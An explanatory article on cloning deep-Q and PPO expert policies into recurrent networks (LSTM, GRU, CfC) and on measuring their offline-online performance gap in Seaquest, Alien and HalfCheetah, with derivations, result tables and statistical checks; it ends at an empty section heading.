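# Recurrent policies trained offline on deep-Q expert trajectories and their closed-loop performance

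## Imitation learning with a network that has memory

Imitation learning trains a program to do a task from recordings of an expert doing it. The expert may be a person or another program that has already learned the task by trial and error. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a neural network to output what the expert did at each moment, given what the expert observed. This is ordinary supervised learning, as used to train image classifiers. It happens offline, meaning that the network does not act in the task while it trains. After training, the network is put in control to measure how well it does the task.

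A network trained to imitate recorded expert behavior often does worse when it acts on its own than its error on the recordings would suggest. *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control* (Tumma, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) studies this gap in recurrent networks, which carry a memory between time steps. For the two Atari games in the experiment, the expert was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates how much future reward each available action will bring. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate.

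### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The agent acts on an environment, such as a game or a simulated robot. At each time step, the environment has a state, which is a complete description of its situation. The agent receives an observation, which may contain less information than the state, and outputs an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward.

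An agent's observation can leave out much of the environment's state. In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) point out that 128 bytes of console memory determine the full state of an Atari 2600 game, but the player sees only the screen. If the current observation contains everything relevant to what happens next, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP); otherwise, it is partially observable.

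A policy maps what the agent has observed so far to an action, or to a probability for each action. An episode runs from a reset of the environment to the end of the game or a time limit, and the return is the total reward over the episode. A rollout is one episode played by a policy. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained the first DQNs on a discounted return, which shrinks each reward by a factor γ for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. People usually judge a trained agent by its undiscounted return, averaged over many episodes.

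### Two Atari games and a running robot

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced ALE, software that runs games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, and presents each one as a reinforcement learning problem. An observation is one screen, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and the emulator produces 60 screens per second of play. The agent has 18 actions: nine joystick positions, each with or without the fire button. The reward is typically the change in the game's score.

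In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, fires torpedoes at sharks and enemy submarines, and picks up divers. According to the Farama Foundation's *Seaquest* documentation, each hit initially scores 20 points and each rescued diver 50. These values rise as the player keeps surfacing with divers, up to 90 and 1,000. Oxygen runs down at a constant rate, and a submarine blows up if it surfaces too late or touches anything except a diver. The player starts with four submarines. Because the point values rise during the game, a policy that dies early misses the part of the episode where most points are available.

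In the maze game Alien, the player moves through a spaceship with three aliens, destroying their eggs and using a flamethrower to turn the aliens away. Farama's *Alien* lists eggs, aliens, special prizes and a power-up called the pulsar as the sources of points. The pulsar lets the player kill aliens for a while. The player loses a life when an alien catches them.

Atari games are entirely deterministic, so an agent can do very well by memorising one sequence of actions and ignoring the screen, according to Farama's *Environments*. This matters for imitation because a perfect copy of the expert, starting from the same point, would replay the recording. The usual remedy is "sticky actions", where the emulator has a 25% probability of repeating the previous action instead of taking the one the agent has just chosen.

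The third environment, HalfCheetah, runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator used in robot control research. The robot is two-dimensional and has nine body parts, and the policy sets six torques, each between −1 and 1, at the thighs, shins and feet. Farama's *Half Cheetah* gives the reward at each step as the forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques. An episode always lasts 1,000 steps of 0.05 seconds. A stumble therefore only slows the robot, whereas a collision in Seaquest destroys a submarine.

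### What a single frame leaves out

A single frame of Pong shows where the ball and paddles are but not which way the ball is travelling, and the correct paddle position depends mostly on the ball's direction. The problem is therefore partially observable if the agent gets one frame at a time.

Mnih and colleagues got round this by stacking frames. They shrank each screen to 84 × 84 grey pixels and gave the network the last four as a single 84 × 84 × 4 input, so it could work out velocity by comparing positions. The agent also acts only on every fourth frame and repeats its action in between, so the four stacked inputs cover 16 raw frames, or about a quarter of a second (*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, 2019). This very short history seems to be enough for these games. Hausknecht and Stone checked the 49 games in the standard DQN test set and could not identify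 one that was still partially observable given four frames.

The other option is to feed in one frame at a time and use a network with memory. Hausknecht and Stone replaced one layer of a DQN with a recurrent layer and trained it on single frames. Across nine games it did about as well as the stacked version, but some scores differed widely. The recurrent network scored 2,875 against 519 on Frostbite, but 3,269 against 6,923 on Beam Rider. They concluded that recurrence brings no systematic advantage in learning to play. However, when they took agents trained on normal games and blanked out frames at random during the test, the recurrent agents kept more of their original score than the stacked ones.

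How much a network needs memory depends on the environment. Nine of the 17 numbers in HalfCheetah's observation are velocities, so a network without memory lacks little there. For the Atari games, Tumma and colleagues used inputs of 84 × 84 × 3. If the 3 stands for colour channels, as in the raw screen, all information about motion has to come from the network's memory. The input contains some of that information if the 3 stands for successive frames.

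### Recurrent networks and their gates

The memory of a recurrent network is its hidden state, a vector h that the network recomputes at every step from its own previous value and the new input x. In the plain version the update is

h_t = tanh(W_rec h_{t−1} + W_inp x_t + b)

The recurrent weight matrix W_rec mixes the old hidden state into the new one, h_t. W_inp mixes in the input, and b is a constant offset. tanh squeezes each entry into the range from −1 to 1, and a further layer turns h_t into an action. The weights are the same at every step, so whatever the network retains of a frame from twenty steps back has passed through W_rec and tanh twenty times. Long memories are hard to learn because the trace of an old input, and with it the training signal, tends to shrink at each pass.

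The long short-term memory network (LSTM) deals with this by adding a separate memory cell c and three gates. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current input and the previous output, by which the network multiplies some other quantity: 0 blocks it and 1 lets it through. With g_t as the new content on offer, the cell follows

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell survives and the input gate i how much new content enters. An output gate o then sets how much of the cell shows up in the hidden state, h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t). As *Optimizing and Contrasting Recurrent Neural Network Architectures* (2015) explains, the output gate allows the cell to hold something that is irrelevant now but may matter later. With f at 1 and i at 0 the cell keeps its content unchanged for as long as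 the gates stay there; with f at 0.9, about 12% is left after twenty steps.

The original LSTM had no forget gate, so it could not clear its own memory. *LSTM* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015) compared the standard design with eight variants over 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. No variant was significantly better, and the forget gate was one of the network's two most important parts. None of those tasks involved control, so the result is weak evidence about which network makes a good policy.

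Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, proposed a simpler unit, now known as the gated recurrent unit (GRU). It has no separate cell and only two gates. The reset gate decides how much of the old hidden state goes into computing a candidate for the new one; near 0, the candidate depends on the current input alone. The update gate z then mixes old state and candidate n:

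h_t = z_t ⊙ h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) ⊙ n_t

The closed-form continuous-time network (CfC) has similar equations but a different origin. It developed from liquid time-constant networks, which describe each neuron by a differential equation. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026) describes how these networks replace the neuron's fixed time constant with an input-dependent function, so the neuron can react fast when its input changes and slowly when it does not. Running such a network requires a numerical equation solver at every step, which is slow. In *Closed-form continuous-time neural networks*, Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2022) found an approximate solution that needs no solver, and built a trainable network on it that ran between ten and 100,000 times faster than the solver-based kind. The solution contained an exponential decay that drove the hidden state quickly towards a constant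 and made the training signal vanish, so they replaced the decay with a gentler S-shaped function (a sigmoid, σ).

In their version the elapsed time between inputs appears inside the sigmoid. Tumma and colleagues work with fixed time steps and drop it, which leaves

h_t = σ(F) ⊙ G + [1 − σ(F)] ⊙ H

G and H are two plain recurrent networks of the tanh form above, with separate weights. Each computes a candidate hidden state from h_{t−1} and x_t. F is a linear function of h_{t−1} and x_t, and the gate σ(F) blends the two candidates. For example, if G gives 0.5 for one entry, H gives −0.5 and the gate is 0.8, the new value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.3. If the gate is 1 for every entry, the CfC reduces to G, a plain recurrent network.

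The gate in a CfC blends two newly computed candidates, whereas a GRU can copy its old hidden state forward unchanged and an LSTM can do the same with its cell. The CfC has no such direct path, so everything it retains has to pass through recurrent weights and a tanh at each step. Other things being equal, this should give it a shorter memory.

### Cloning the expert

To train any of these networks to imitate the expert, the experimenter feeds it the observations from an expert trajectory in order. A trajectory is the record of observations and actions from one episode. The network updates its hidden state with each observation, and a loss function compares its output with the expert's action at that step. Backpropagation through time then traces each error back through the earlier hidden states to adjust the weights.

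The loss depends on the kind of action. In Atari the actions are discrete, and the network outputs a probability for each. The loss is the cross-entropy, which for a single expert action comes to the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to it:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p_t(a_t)

Here a_t is the expert's action at step t and T is the number of steps. The loss at a step is 0.105 if the network gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if it gives 0.5, and 3.0 if it gives 0.05. In HalfCheetah the actions are torques, which vary continuously, so the loss is the mean squared error, the average of (a_t − â_t)², where â_t is the network's output. If the expert applies a torque of 0.6 to a joint and the clone applies 0.5, the squared error for that joint is 0.01.

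Neither loss includes the reward, and both weight every step equally, whether the expert is crossing empty water or has half a second to dodge a shark.

### Scoring on a recording and playing the game

The finished clone can be tested in open loop or in closed loop. In open loop, the tester runs it on expert trajectories held out of training and compares its actions with the expert's. The average error is the offline loss. Each observation comes from the recording, whatever the clone's previous action was. In closed loop, each action goes to the emulator or simulator, and the next observation depends on it. Tumma and colleagues show this dependence by writing the observation x_t as x_t(a_{t−1}), a function of the previous action.

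Suppose that in a Seaquest recording a shark approaches from the left, and the expert turns left, fires and hits it. The clone gives the expert's action a probability of 95% at 999 of 1,000 steps, but at this step it gives 5% to firing left and nearly all the rest to firing right. In open loop, this mistake only raises the mean cross-entropy from 0.051 to 0.054, and the shark is gone from the following frames because the expert hit it.

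In closed loop, the torpedo goes the wrong way and the shark survives. The shark may ram the submarine within a second. If it does not, the clone is left facing away from a shark at close range. The expert hits sharks from a distance, so its recordings rarely include this situation. With little training for it, the clone is more likely to make another mistake, which can take it further from anything in the recordings. Its hidden state also now summarises a sequence of frames produced by its own actions, whereas in training it summarised only sequences produced by the expert.

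The offline loss can also overstate the clone's errors. If the expert swims up and to the left where plain left would have done just as well, a clone that goes left has a higher cross-entropy but does no worse in the game.

A cloned policy can have a low offline loss and still get a poor return, partly because its own actions affect what it observes once it is in control. This is true of any clone, with or without memory. A recurrent policy may have a further problem, because one bad frame can still affect the hidden state after the screen has returned to normal.

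## From a deep-Q expert to a trained recurrent imitator

Tumma and colleagues trained an expert for each environment by reinforcement learning, recorded its behavior, and fitted their recurrent networks to the recordings. The experts for the Atari games Seaquest and Alien were deep Q-networks (DQNs). The HalfCheetah expert was a different kind of agent, which matters because some features of the Atari recordings come from how a DQN chooses actions.

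### How a deep Q-network learns

The Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the discounted return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. The correct values, Q*, satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max_a′ Q*(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over any randomness in the environment. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available in the next state.

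A DQN begins with arbitrary estimates and adjusts them until they roughly satisfy this equation. For each step in its experience, it calculates a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), and changes its weights to bring Q(s, a) closer to that target. Suppose the network's estimate for firing a torpedo is 5.0, the reward is 1, and the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 4.5. With γ at 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 4.5 = 5.455, so the update raises the estimate for firing.

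The target contains the network's own estimates, so errors can reinforce themselves. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual safeguards. An older copy of the network, kept fixed for many updates, supplies the values in the target. The agent also stores its past steps in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it, so that one update does not consist of nearly identical frames. During training, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and the highest-valued action otherwise.

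*Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) introduced Ape-X DQN, in which many programs called actors play the game while one program, the learner, trains the network. Each of the 360 actors ran its own copy of the game and added its steps to a shared replay memory of about two million steps. The actors explored at different rates, taking random actions on between 40% and less than 0.1% of steps. The learner sampled a step more often if the network's estimate for it was far from the target.

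Ape-X DQN also uses some improvements to the learning rule that were already available:

- In double Q-learning, the current network picks the best next action and the older copy supplies its value. A plain maximum tends to pick whichever action the network has overestimated.
- The target adds up three steps of real reward before it falls back on an estimate.
- The "dueling" network of Wang and colleagues estimates the value of the state, V(s), separately from the advantage of each action, A(s, a), and combines them as Q = V + A − (mean of A over all actions).

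Across 57 Atari games, Ape-X DQN had a median score of 434% of human performance, compared with 79% for the original DQN, but it used 22.8 billion frames per game while the original used 200 million. Tumma and colleagues trained a tuned version of Ape-X DQN from the RLlib software library until it performed "sufficiently well". They do not report how many actors or frames they used, so the quality of their experts can't be inferred from these scores.

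They also adopted the Ape-X preprocessing, which clips every reward to between −1 and 1. In Seaquest, a shark worth 20 points and a diver worth 50 then both count as 1, so the expert learned to maximise the number of scoring events rather than the score. The preprocessing also converts the frames to greyscale and stacks them, which suggests that the 3 in the imitators' 84 × 84 × 3 input refers to successive frames rather than colour channels, although the standard stack has four frames.

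### The HalfCheetah expert

Tumma and colleagues write in the main text of their paper that they trained a deep Q-network for each environment. According to their appendix, they did so only for the Atari games and trained the HalfCheetah expert with proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

A standard DQN could not have controlled HalfCheetah. It computes a value for each action and picks the action with the largest, so it needs a finite list of actions, and HalfCheetah's six torques vary continuously. Even if each torque could take only ten values, there would be a million combinations. Horgan and colleagues had the same problem when they applied Ape-X to simulated robots, and they added a second network that outputs the action directly.

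PPO lets the agent play for a while, then trains the policy network to make the actions that turned out better than expected more probable. It limits how far one update can move the policy, and it doesn't compare the values of all actions. It works with both discrete and continuous actions, according to *Atari Reinforcement Learning (PPO)*, a guide from Neural Circuit Policies, a software library for CfCs and related networks.

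### One hundred rollouts

Tumma and colleagues recorded 100 rollouts of each expert, storing the observation and action at every step. HalfCheetah episodes have a fixed length of 1,000 steps, so the 100 rollouts contain 100,000 observation-action pairs. Atari episodes vary in length, and the paper doesn't include a total for them.

*Are All Vision Models Created Equal?* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, collected its data differently. It used two million samples per game from DQN experts, which a hundred rollouts would match only if they averaged 20,000 steps, or about 22 minutes of play. Lechner and colleagues also replaced 10% of the expert's actions with random ones during recording, but kept the expert's own choice as the label. The clone therefore learned from the expert's responses to situations that the expert would not have reached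 by itself.

Tumma and colleagues do not say whether their experts took any random actions while being recorded. In a deterministic game with a fixed start, a DQN that always takes its highest-valued action plays the same episode every time, so all 100 rollouts would be identical. Researchers commonly avoid this by having the agent do nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, at the start of each episode, as Wang and colleagues did. Tumma and colleagues do not mention doing this either. If their rollouts were similar, the held-out ones would have been an easy test, and the offline loss would be misleadingly low.

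### Why deep-Q demonstrations are awkward to copy

A step in these games lasts a fifteenth of a second, and it often makes little difference whether the submarine in Seaquest turns now or one step later. The Q-values of the available actions are then almost equal. For a Seaquest agent trained with double Q-learning, Wang and colleagues found an average gap of about 0.04 between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions, while the average state value was about 15. An error of 0.3% in the estimates is enough to reverse the order of the two actions.

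The recorded action can change between frames that look the same, because a small difference in Q-values can change which action the DQN chooses when two are nearly tied. *Policy Distillation* (Rusu et al., 2015) shows two frames of Pong that differ by a few pixels and get different Q-values from a DQN.

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) provide evidence on how arbitrary these choices are in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*. A single update of a DQN's weights changed its highest-valued action in about 10% of states, and in about 5% late in training, when the score was no longer improving. Most of the switches were between actions with different effects. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) reports that in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, the share of changed actions grows to over 20% as updates accumulate.

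An expert's weights are fixed during recording, so this churn does not appear in the data. But an expert saved one update earlier would probably have chosen differently in several percent of states and played about as well. Wang and colleagues argue that the dueling design, which Ape-X DQN uses, is robust to such reorderings of actions, but it does not seem to remove them. Schaul and colleagues measured about 6% churn per update in a recurrent agent with a dueling network and 9% in a double DQN without one, though the two agents differed in many other ways.

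Near-ties act much like label noise for the clone. If it can only guess evenly between two actions at 10% of the steps, those steps add 0.069 to its mean cross-entropy, possibly without lowering its score.

The recordings could have shown which choices were close, because the DQN calculates a value for every action. Tumma and colleagues kept only the action. Rusu and colleagues tested what this loses by training students on DQN teachers in three ways. One group learned to predict the teacher's top action, as in ordinary behaviour cloning. Another learned to reproduce the Q-values themselves, with a mean squared error loss. A third learned to match a probability distribution computed from all the teacher's Q-values:

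p(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(b)/τ)

The temperature τ sets how strongly the distribution favours the best action, and 0.01 worked best. At this temperature, if two actions' Q-values differ by 0.04, the better one gets a probability of 98%. If they differ by only 0.004, it gets 60%, so the student is penalised only slightly for preferring the other.

Students trained on the full distribution did best in all four games. In Breakout they reached 95% of the teacher's score, against 78% for students trained only on the top action. The differences were smaller in Pong (101% against 95%), Q*bert (155% against 148%) and Freeway (104% against 101%). Students that copied the raw Q-values did worst in every game, scoring 34% in Breakout. Rusu and colleagues attribute this to the squared error, which gives little weight to the small differences in Q-value that decide the action. They also suggest that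 copying only the top action can amplify noise in the teacher. Their students had no recurrent memory, so it is uncertain how much Tumma and colleagues' clones would have gained. The technique is still used in *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025), which stores the teacher's whole vector of Q-values for its students.

Demonstrations from a good DQN also rarely show how to recover from bad positions. Schaul and colleagues note that any single greedy policy, one that always takes the highest-valued action, produces a very narrow range of experience in a nearly deterministic environment like Atari. An Ape-X expert may be able to recover from a bad position, since its training included poor play from its most random actors. But an imitator can't learn this ability from the recordings if the expert never needs it while being recorded.

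The HalfCheetah data also has this last problem, but it doesn't have the near-ties. A PPO policy computes torques as a smooth function of the observation, so a tiny change in the observation usually causes only a tiny change in the action.

### The imitator network

For the Atari games, each observation first goes through three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image to detect local patterns. The first layer has 64 filters and the other two have 128 each, all 5 × 5 and moving two pixels at a time. An averaging layer then condenses the result into a vector. For HalfCheetah, where the observation is already a short list of numbers, two dense layers of 256 units replace the convolutions.

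The vector goes into the recurrent module, which is the part that Tumma and colleagues varied. Its hidden state has 64 numbers. The output layer gives action probabilities in Atari and torques in HalfCheetah, where a tanh keeps them within the allowed range. A purely convolutional network without memory served as a comparison.

The paper gives these parameter counts for the ordinary versions of the recurrent modules, before any reduction in rank or sparsity:

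| Module | Sets of weights | Parameters, as printed | Of which recurrent weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 1 | 20,544 | 4,096 |
| CfC | 3 | 61,632 | 12,288 |
| GRU | 3 | 61,632 | 12,288 |
| LSTM | 4 | 81,726 | 16,384 |

One set has 64 × 64 recurrent weights, 64 × 256 input weights and 64 offsets, for a total of 20,544. Four sets make 82,176, so the LSTM figure is probably a misprint. The counts are also based on an input of 256 numbers, which matches the HalfCheetah network. The last Atari convolution has 128 channels, so if the averaging covers the whole image, the Atari modules are smaller than the sizes in the table.

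All the modules have the same hidden size, but their parameter counts differ, and an LSTM has four times as many parameters as a plain RNN. In the Atari networks, most of the parameters are outside the recurrent module. The three convolutional layers have about 620,000 in total, ten times as many as the CfC in the table.

### Cutting episodes into windows

Backpropagation through time has to store the network's activity at every step it traces back through, which takes a lot of memory for an episode of several thousand frames. Practitioners therefore usually cut the recordings into windows of fixed length. A 1,000-step HalfCheetah episode makes 20 windows of 50 steps, or 951 if the windows may overlap. Each weight update uses a batch of windows, processed in parallel, with the loss summed over all their steps. The recurrent agent in Schaul and colleagues' study trained on batches of 32 windows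 of 80 steps.

A window that starts in the middle of an episode needs a starting hidden state. The simplest choice is a vector of zeros, as in the example code of Neural Circuit Policies. The network must then predict the expert's first few actions in each window with almost no memory. The alternative is to process the windows in order and carry the hidden state between them. In either case, the training signal stops at the edge of the window. With 50-step windows, an error at step 60 of an episode cannot train the network to retain information from step 5.

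Tumma and colleagues do not say whether they trained on windows or, if they did, how long the windows were. They also omit the batch size, how they split the rollouts into training and held-out sets, and how they handled the hidden state between windows. These omissions matter in a study of memory because a clone trained on 16-step windows and one trained on whole episodes could learn to use their hidden states quite differently.

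### Training and choosing a model

Tumma and colleagues trained the models for 150 epochs, or passes through the data, using Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. They tried learning rates of 0.00005, 0.0001 and 0.0005. They trained each model from three random seeds and averaged the results, so that a lucky choice of which weights to fix at zero would not decide a comparison involving the sparse versions.

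They also replaced the software's default starting values, which differ between architectures. Every full recurrent matrix instead starts out orthogonal, so it rotates or reflects the hidden state without changing its length. They trained each of the four recurrent architectures in 20 combinations of rank and sparsity. Adding the memoryless network makes 81 models per environment, or 243 training runs even at a single learning rate.

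They chose among the learning rates using only the loss on held-out recordings. They did not use performance in the game, so the selection did not bias the closed-loop test. But the chosen network may not be the best player of those trained, because a learning rate that gave a slightly higher loss but a much better return would have been rejected without being tested in the game.

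## How the offline-online gap is measured

Tumma and colleagues say they study the "offline-online generalization gap" of recurrent networks but give no formula for it. They report each network's loss on held-out recordings and its return in the game separately. Subtracting one from the other would make no sense, because cross-entropy and squared torque error don't have the same units as a game score.

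Researchers can measure the offline-online gap by comparing the imitator's return with the expert's, checking whether imitators with lower offline losses also get higher returns, or measuring the imitator's action errors on both the expert's recorded trajectories and its own rollouts.

### Shortfall in return

The simplest measure uses only returns:

shortfall = 1 − R_imitator / R_expert

Each return R is a mean over many episodes, and the imitator and the expert play under the same conditions. The expert-normalised return is the imitator's R divided by the expert's, and the shortfall is one minus that ratio. If the expert averages 10,000 points and the imitator 9,000, the expert-normalised return is 0.90 and the shortfall is 0.10. The shortfall is negative if the imitator outscores the expert, as Rusu and colleagues' student networks did in Q*bert.

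This formula does not include the offline loss, so two networks can both have a shortfall of 0.30 for different reasons. One may copy the expert badly even on the recordings, while the other copies it almost perfectly there but fails in the game. Offline results would overstate only the second network's performance. The shortfall is therefore most useful when reported with the offline loss. Tumma and colleagues report the returns in tables but the losses only in plots, so readers can compare the losses only roughly.

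### Rank correlation between loss and return

A researcher with many imitators may want to know whether the offline loss picks out the best player. The usual statistic for this is Spearman's rank correlation. The researcher ranks n models by loss and again by return, from lowest to highest both times, and takes the difference d_i between each model's two ranks. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

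A ρ of −1 means a lower loss always goes with a higher return. At 0 the two rankings are unrelated, and a positive ρ means models with lower losses tend to have lower returns. For example, if five models with loss ranks 1 to 5 have return ranks 5, 3, 4, 2 and 1, the squared differences add up to 38, so ρ = 1 − 228/120 = −0.9.

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, applied this statistic to 82 saved networks that control a robot arm, using 930 trials on the real arm. To check whether a correlation could be due to chance, Cowling compared it with the correlations in 20,000 random shuffles of the data. The networks had trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations. More demonstrations lower the error and raise the success rate, which is enough to make the two correlate. To remove this effect, Cowling also subtracted from each value the average for networks trained on the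 same number of demonstrations, and the correlation disappeared.

Tumma and colleagues trained all their imitators on the same number of rollouts, so differences in the amount of data can't produce a correlation between loss and return. Differences in architecture could still produce one. If GRUs had both higher losses and lower returns than LSTMs, the correlation across all models would be strong even if the loss didn't help choose between two LSTMs.

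Noise in the returns has the opposite effect and weakens the correlation. The unperturbed scores of the 80 recurrent networks that Tumma and colleagues tested in Seaquest have a standard deviation of 0.071. Noise as large as the reported standard errors would alone produce a standard deviation of about 0.052, so just over half of the variance among the scores could be noise. Even a loss that ranked the networks' true abilities perfectly would then have a correlation of only about −0.7 with the measured scores.

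### Disagreement with the expert on the imitator's own states

The remaining measure compares action errors with action errors, so both terms have the same units:

gap = E_imitator[ℓ(a, a*)] − E_expert[ℓ(a, a*)]

Here a is the imitator's action and a* is the action the expert would take on the same observation. For discrete actions, ℓ is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match; for torques, it is the squared difference. The first average is over steps in the imitator's own rollouts, and the second is over steps in held-out expert trajectories. If an imitator disagrees with the expert on 23% of steps in its own rollouts and 8% in the held-out trajectories, the gap is 15 percentage points.

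Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, use this difference to split an imitator's error on its own rollouts into the ordinary loss on the expert's trajectories and the error added because the imitator reaches different states. They call the added error the covariate shift, although the term more often refers to the change in the states themselves. For HalfCheetah and three other simulated robots, the loss on the expert's trajectories and the error on the imitator's own rollouts converged more slowly under behaviour cloning than under methods designed to reduce the shift. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, propose the error on the imitator's own rollouts as the field's standard measure of success.

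If the expert is a person, someone has to label the imitator's games by hand, but a trained DQN can label them automatically. As the imitator plays, the tester also passes each observation to the DQN and records the action with the highest Q-value, but sends only the imitator's action to the game. The DQN has no memory of its own, so it needs only the current stack of frames, while a recurrent expert would have to process the whole episode from the start. The tester can use the PPO expert for HalfCheetah in the same way, taking its average torques as the labels. Tumma and colleagues did not report this measure, but anyone with the saved experts and imitators could calculate it.

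Counting disagreements treats every mistake as equally bad, although many of a DQN's choices are near-ties. The DQN's Q-values offer a way to weight them. Spencer and colleagues use a known result, the performance difference lemma, which in terms of returns is

R_expert − R_imitator = E_imitator Σ_t [Q(s_t, a*_t) − Q(s_t, a_t)]

Q(s, a) is the expected return if the policy takes action a in state s and the expert plays from then on. Suppose the imitator plays the first t steps of an episode and the expert plays the rest. Each term in the sum is the return lost by switching to the expert one step later. The terms add up to the difference in return between an episode played entirely by the expert and one played entirely by the imitator.

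Suppose an imitator disagrees with the expert on 200 steps of an episode. On 195 of them, the two chosen actions differ in Q-value by 0.04, which was the average gap between the top two actions for Wang and colleagues' Seaquest agent. On the other five, they differ by 3. The total loss in Q-value is 7.8 from the 195 near-ties and 15 from the five serious mistakes, but a plain count of disagreements would give those five mistakes a weight of only 2.5%.

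A DQN's Q-values are estimates of discounted and clipped rewards, so the sum will not match the difference in game score exactly. The estimates may also be poor in states that the DQN rarely saw in training, which are the states a failing imitator tends to reach. The unweighted measure can also show low disagreement for an imitator whose return is very low. For example, an imitator that dies early in every game of Seaquest sees mostly the easy opening, where it may agree with the expert on nearly all frames.

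### How Tumma and colleagues tested their imitators

Tumma and colleagues let each agent play 10 episodes and averaged the returns. They did this once with normal observations and again with perturbed ones. A perturbation changes only what the policy receives as input, while the game or simulation carries on as usual. For Atari they used five:

- Cutout removes some pixels from the centre of the image.
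- Brighten adds a constant to every pixel value.
- Darken subtracts a constant from every pixel value.
- Noise adds random numbers drawn from a uniform distribution.
- Blur smooths the image with a Gaussian filter.

HalfCheetah's observation is a list of numbers, and the tests changed it in three ways. Noise adds normally distributed random numbers, dropout masks some of the entries, and offset moves all entries up or down by the same amount. The paper does not report how large the changes were, so another laboratory could not set up the same test from it.

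Each perturbation affects an input with a probability of 0.1. An episode of 1,000 steps therefore contains about 100 perturbed inputs, usually with several clean ones in between. Those clean inputs may not be enough to clear the effect of a perturbation from a recurrent policy's hidden state. The chance of 20 clean inputs in a row is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so a network whose memory reaches back 20 steps has at least one perturbed input in memory 88% of the time.

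Tumma and colleagues divided each imitator's score by the expert's score with the same type of observations, normal or perturbed.

### Scores without perturbation

These are the unperturbed, expert-normalised returns of the ordinary networks, with full rank and no weights removed. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Network | Seaquest | Alien | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 0.97 (0.04) | 1.20 (0.21) | 0.934 (0.003) |
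| RNN | 0.92 (0.04) | 0.97 (0.09) | 0.938 (0.003) |
| LSTM | 0.90 (0.05) | 1.00 (0.14) | 0.951 (0.003) |
| GRU | 0.82 (0.04) | 0.60 (0.10) | 0.937 (0.004) |
| CNN (no memory) | 0.77 (0.05) | 0.64 (0.09) | 0.90 (0.003) |

Without perturbations, the gap is often small. The CfC loses 3% of the expert's return in Seaquest, and all four recurrent networks lose between 5% and 7% in HalfCheetah. In Alien, three of the five networks score about as well as the expert or better, though the standard errors are so large that the CfC's true score could plausibly be between 0.8 and 1.6. The clear shortfalls, of 18% to 40%, are those of the GRU and the memoryless network in the two Atari games.

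Other results for simulated robots are similar. Spencer and colleagues cloned each expert from 25 trajectories, using networks with no special remedy for covariate shift. In HalfCheetah the clone averaged 4,605 and the expert 4,487. The clone's expert-normalised return was 0.97 for Walker2d, 0.92 for Hopper and 0.80 for Ant. Spencer and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks are too easy to show the compounding errors that occur with real robots. For a harder test on similar robots, Laskey and colleagues kept only 50 observation-action pairs from each demonstration.

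The size of the gap therefore depends on the kind of network, how much data the imitator had, and how hard the task was. Tumma and colleagues' recurrent networks had a fairly easy test, with 100 full rollouts and normal observations, which left little room for one good architecture to outperform another.

### Is 0.97 better than 0.90?

In Seaquest the CfC scored 0.97 with a standard error of 0.04, and the LSTM scored 0.90 with a standard error of 0.05. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

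√(0.04² + 0.05²) = 0.064

The difference of 0.07 is thus about 1.1 standard errors. Two equally good networks would differ by at least this much in roughly 27% of such experiments. A 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.06 to 0.20, so the data are consistent with anything from a small advantage for the LSTM to a large one for the CfC. The CfC's lead of 0.20 over the memoryless network is about 3.1 standard errors, which is much harder to attribute to chance. In Alien, the CfC's lead over the LSTM is also 0.20, but this is only 0.8 standard errors.

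The pruned networks give another reason for caution. The CfC is the best of the ordinary networks in Seaquest, but CfCs come last when the scores that Tumma and colleagues report are averaged over all 20 combinations of rank and sparsity. The averages are 0.92 for LSTMs and plain RNNs, 0.89 for GRUs and 0.85 for CfCs. This may be because pruning hurts CfCs more when the observations are normal, but the order of the ordinary networks is still based on one configuration of each.

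Choosing the network with the best score also overstates how good that network is. If all 80 recurrent networks had a true score of 0.90 and a standard error of 0.05, the highest measured score would average about 1.02 by luck alone. The actual best was 1.07, for a plain RNN of rank 16 with 80% of its recurrent weights removed. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) discusses the same bias in papers that report an agent's best score during training. Testing the selected network again on new episodes removes the bias.

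### Episodes and training seeds

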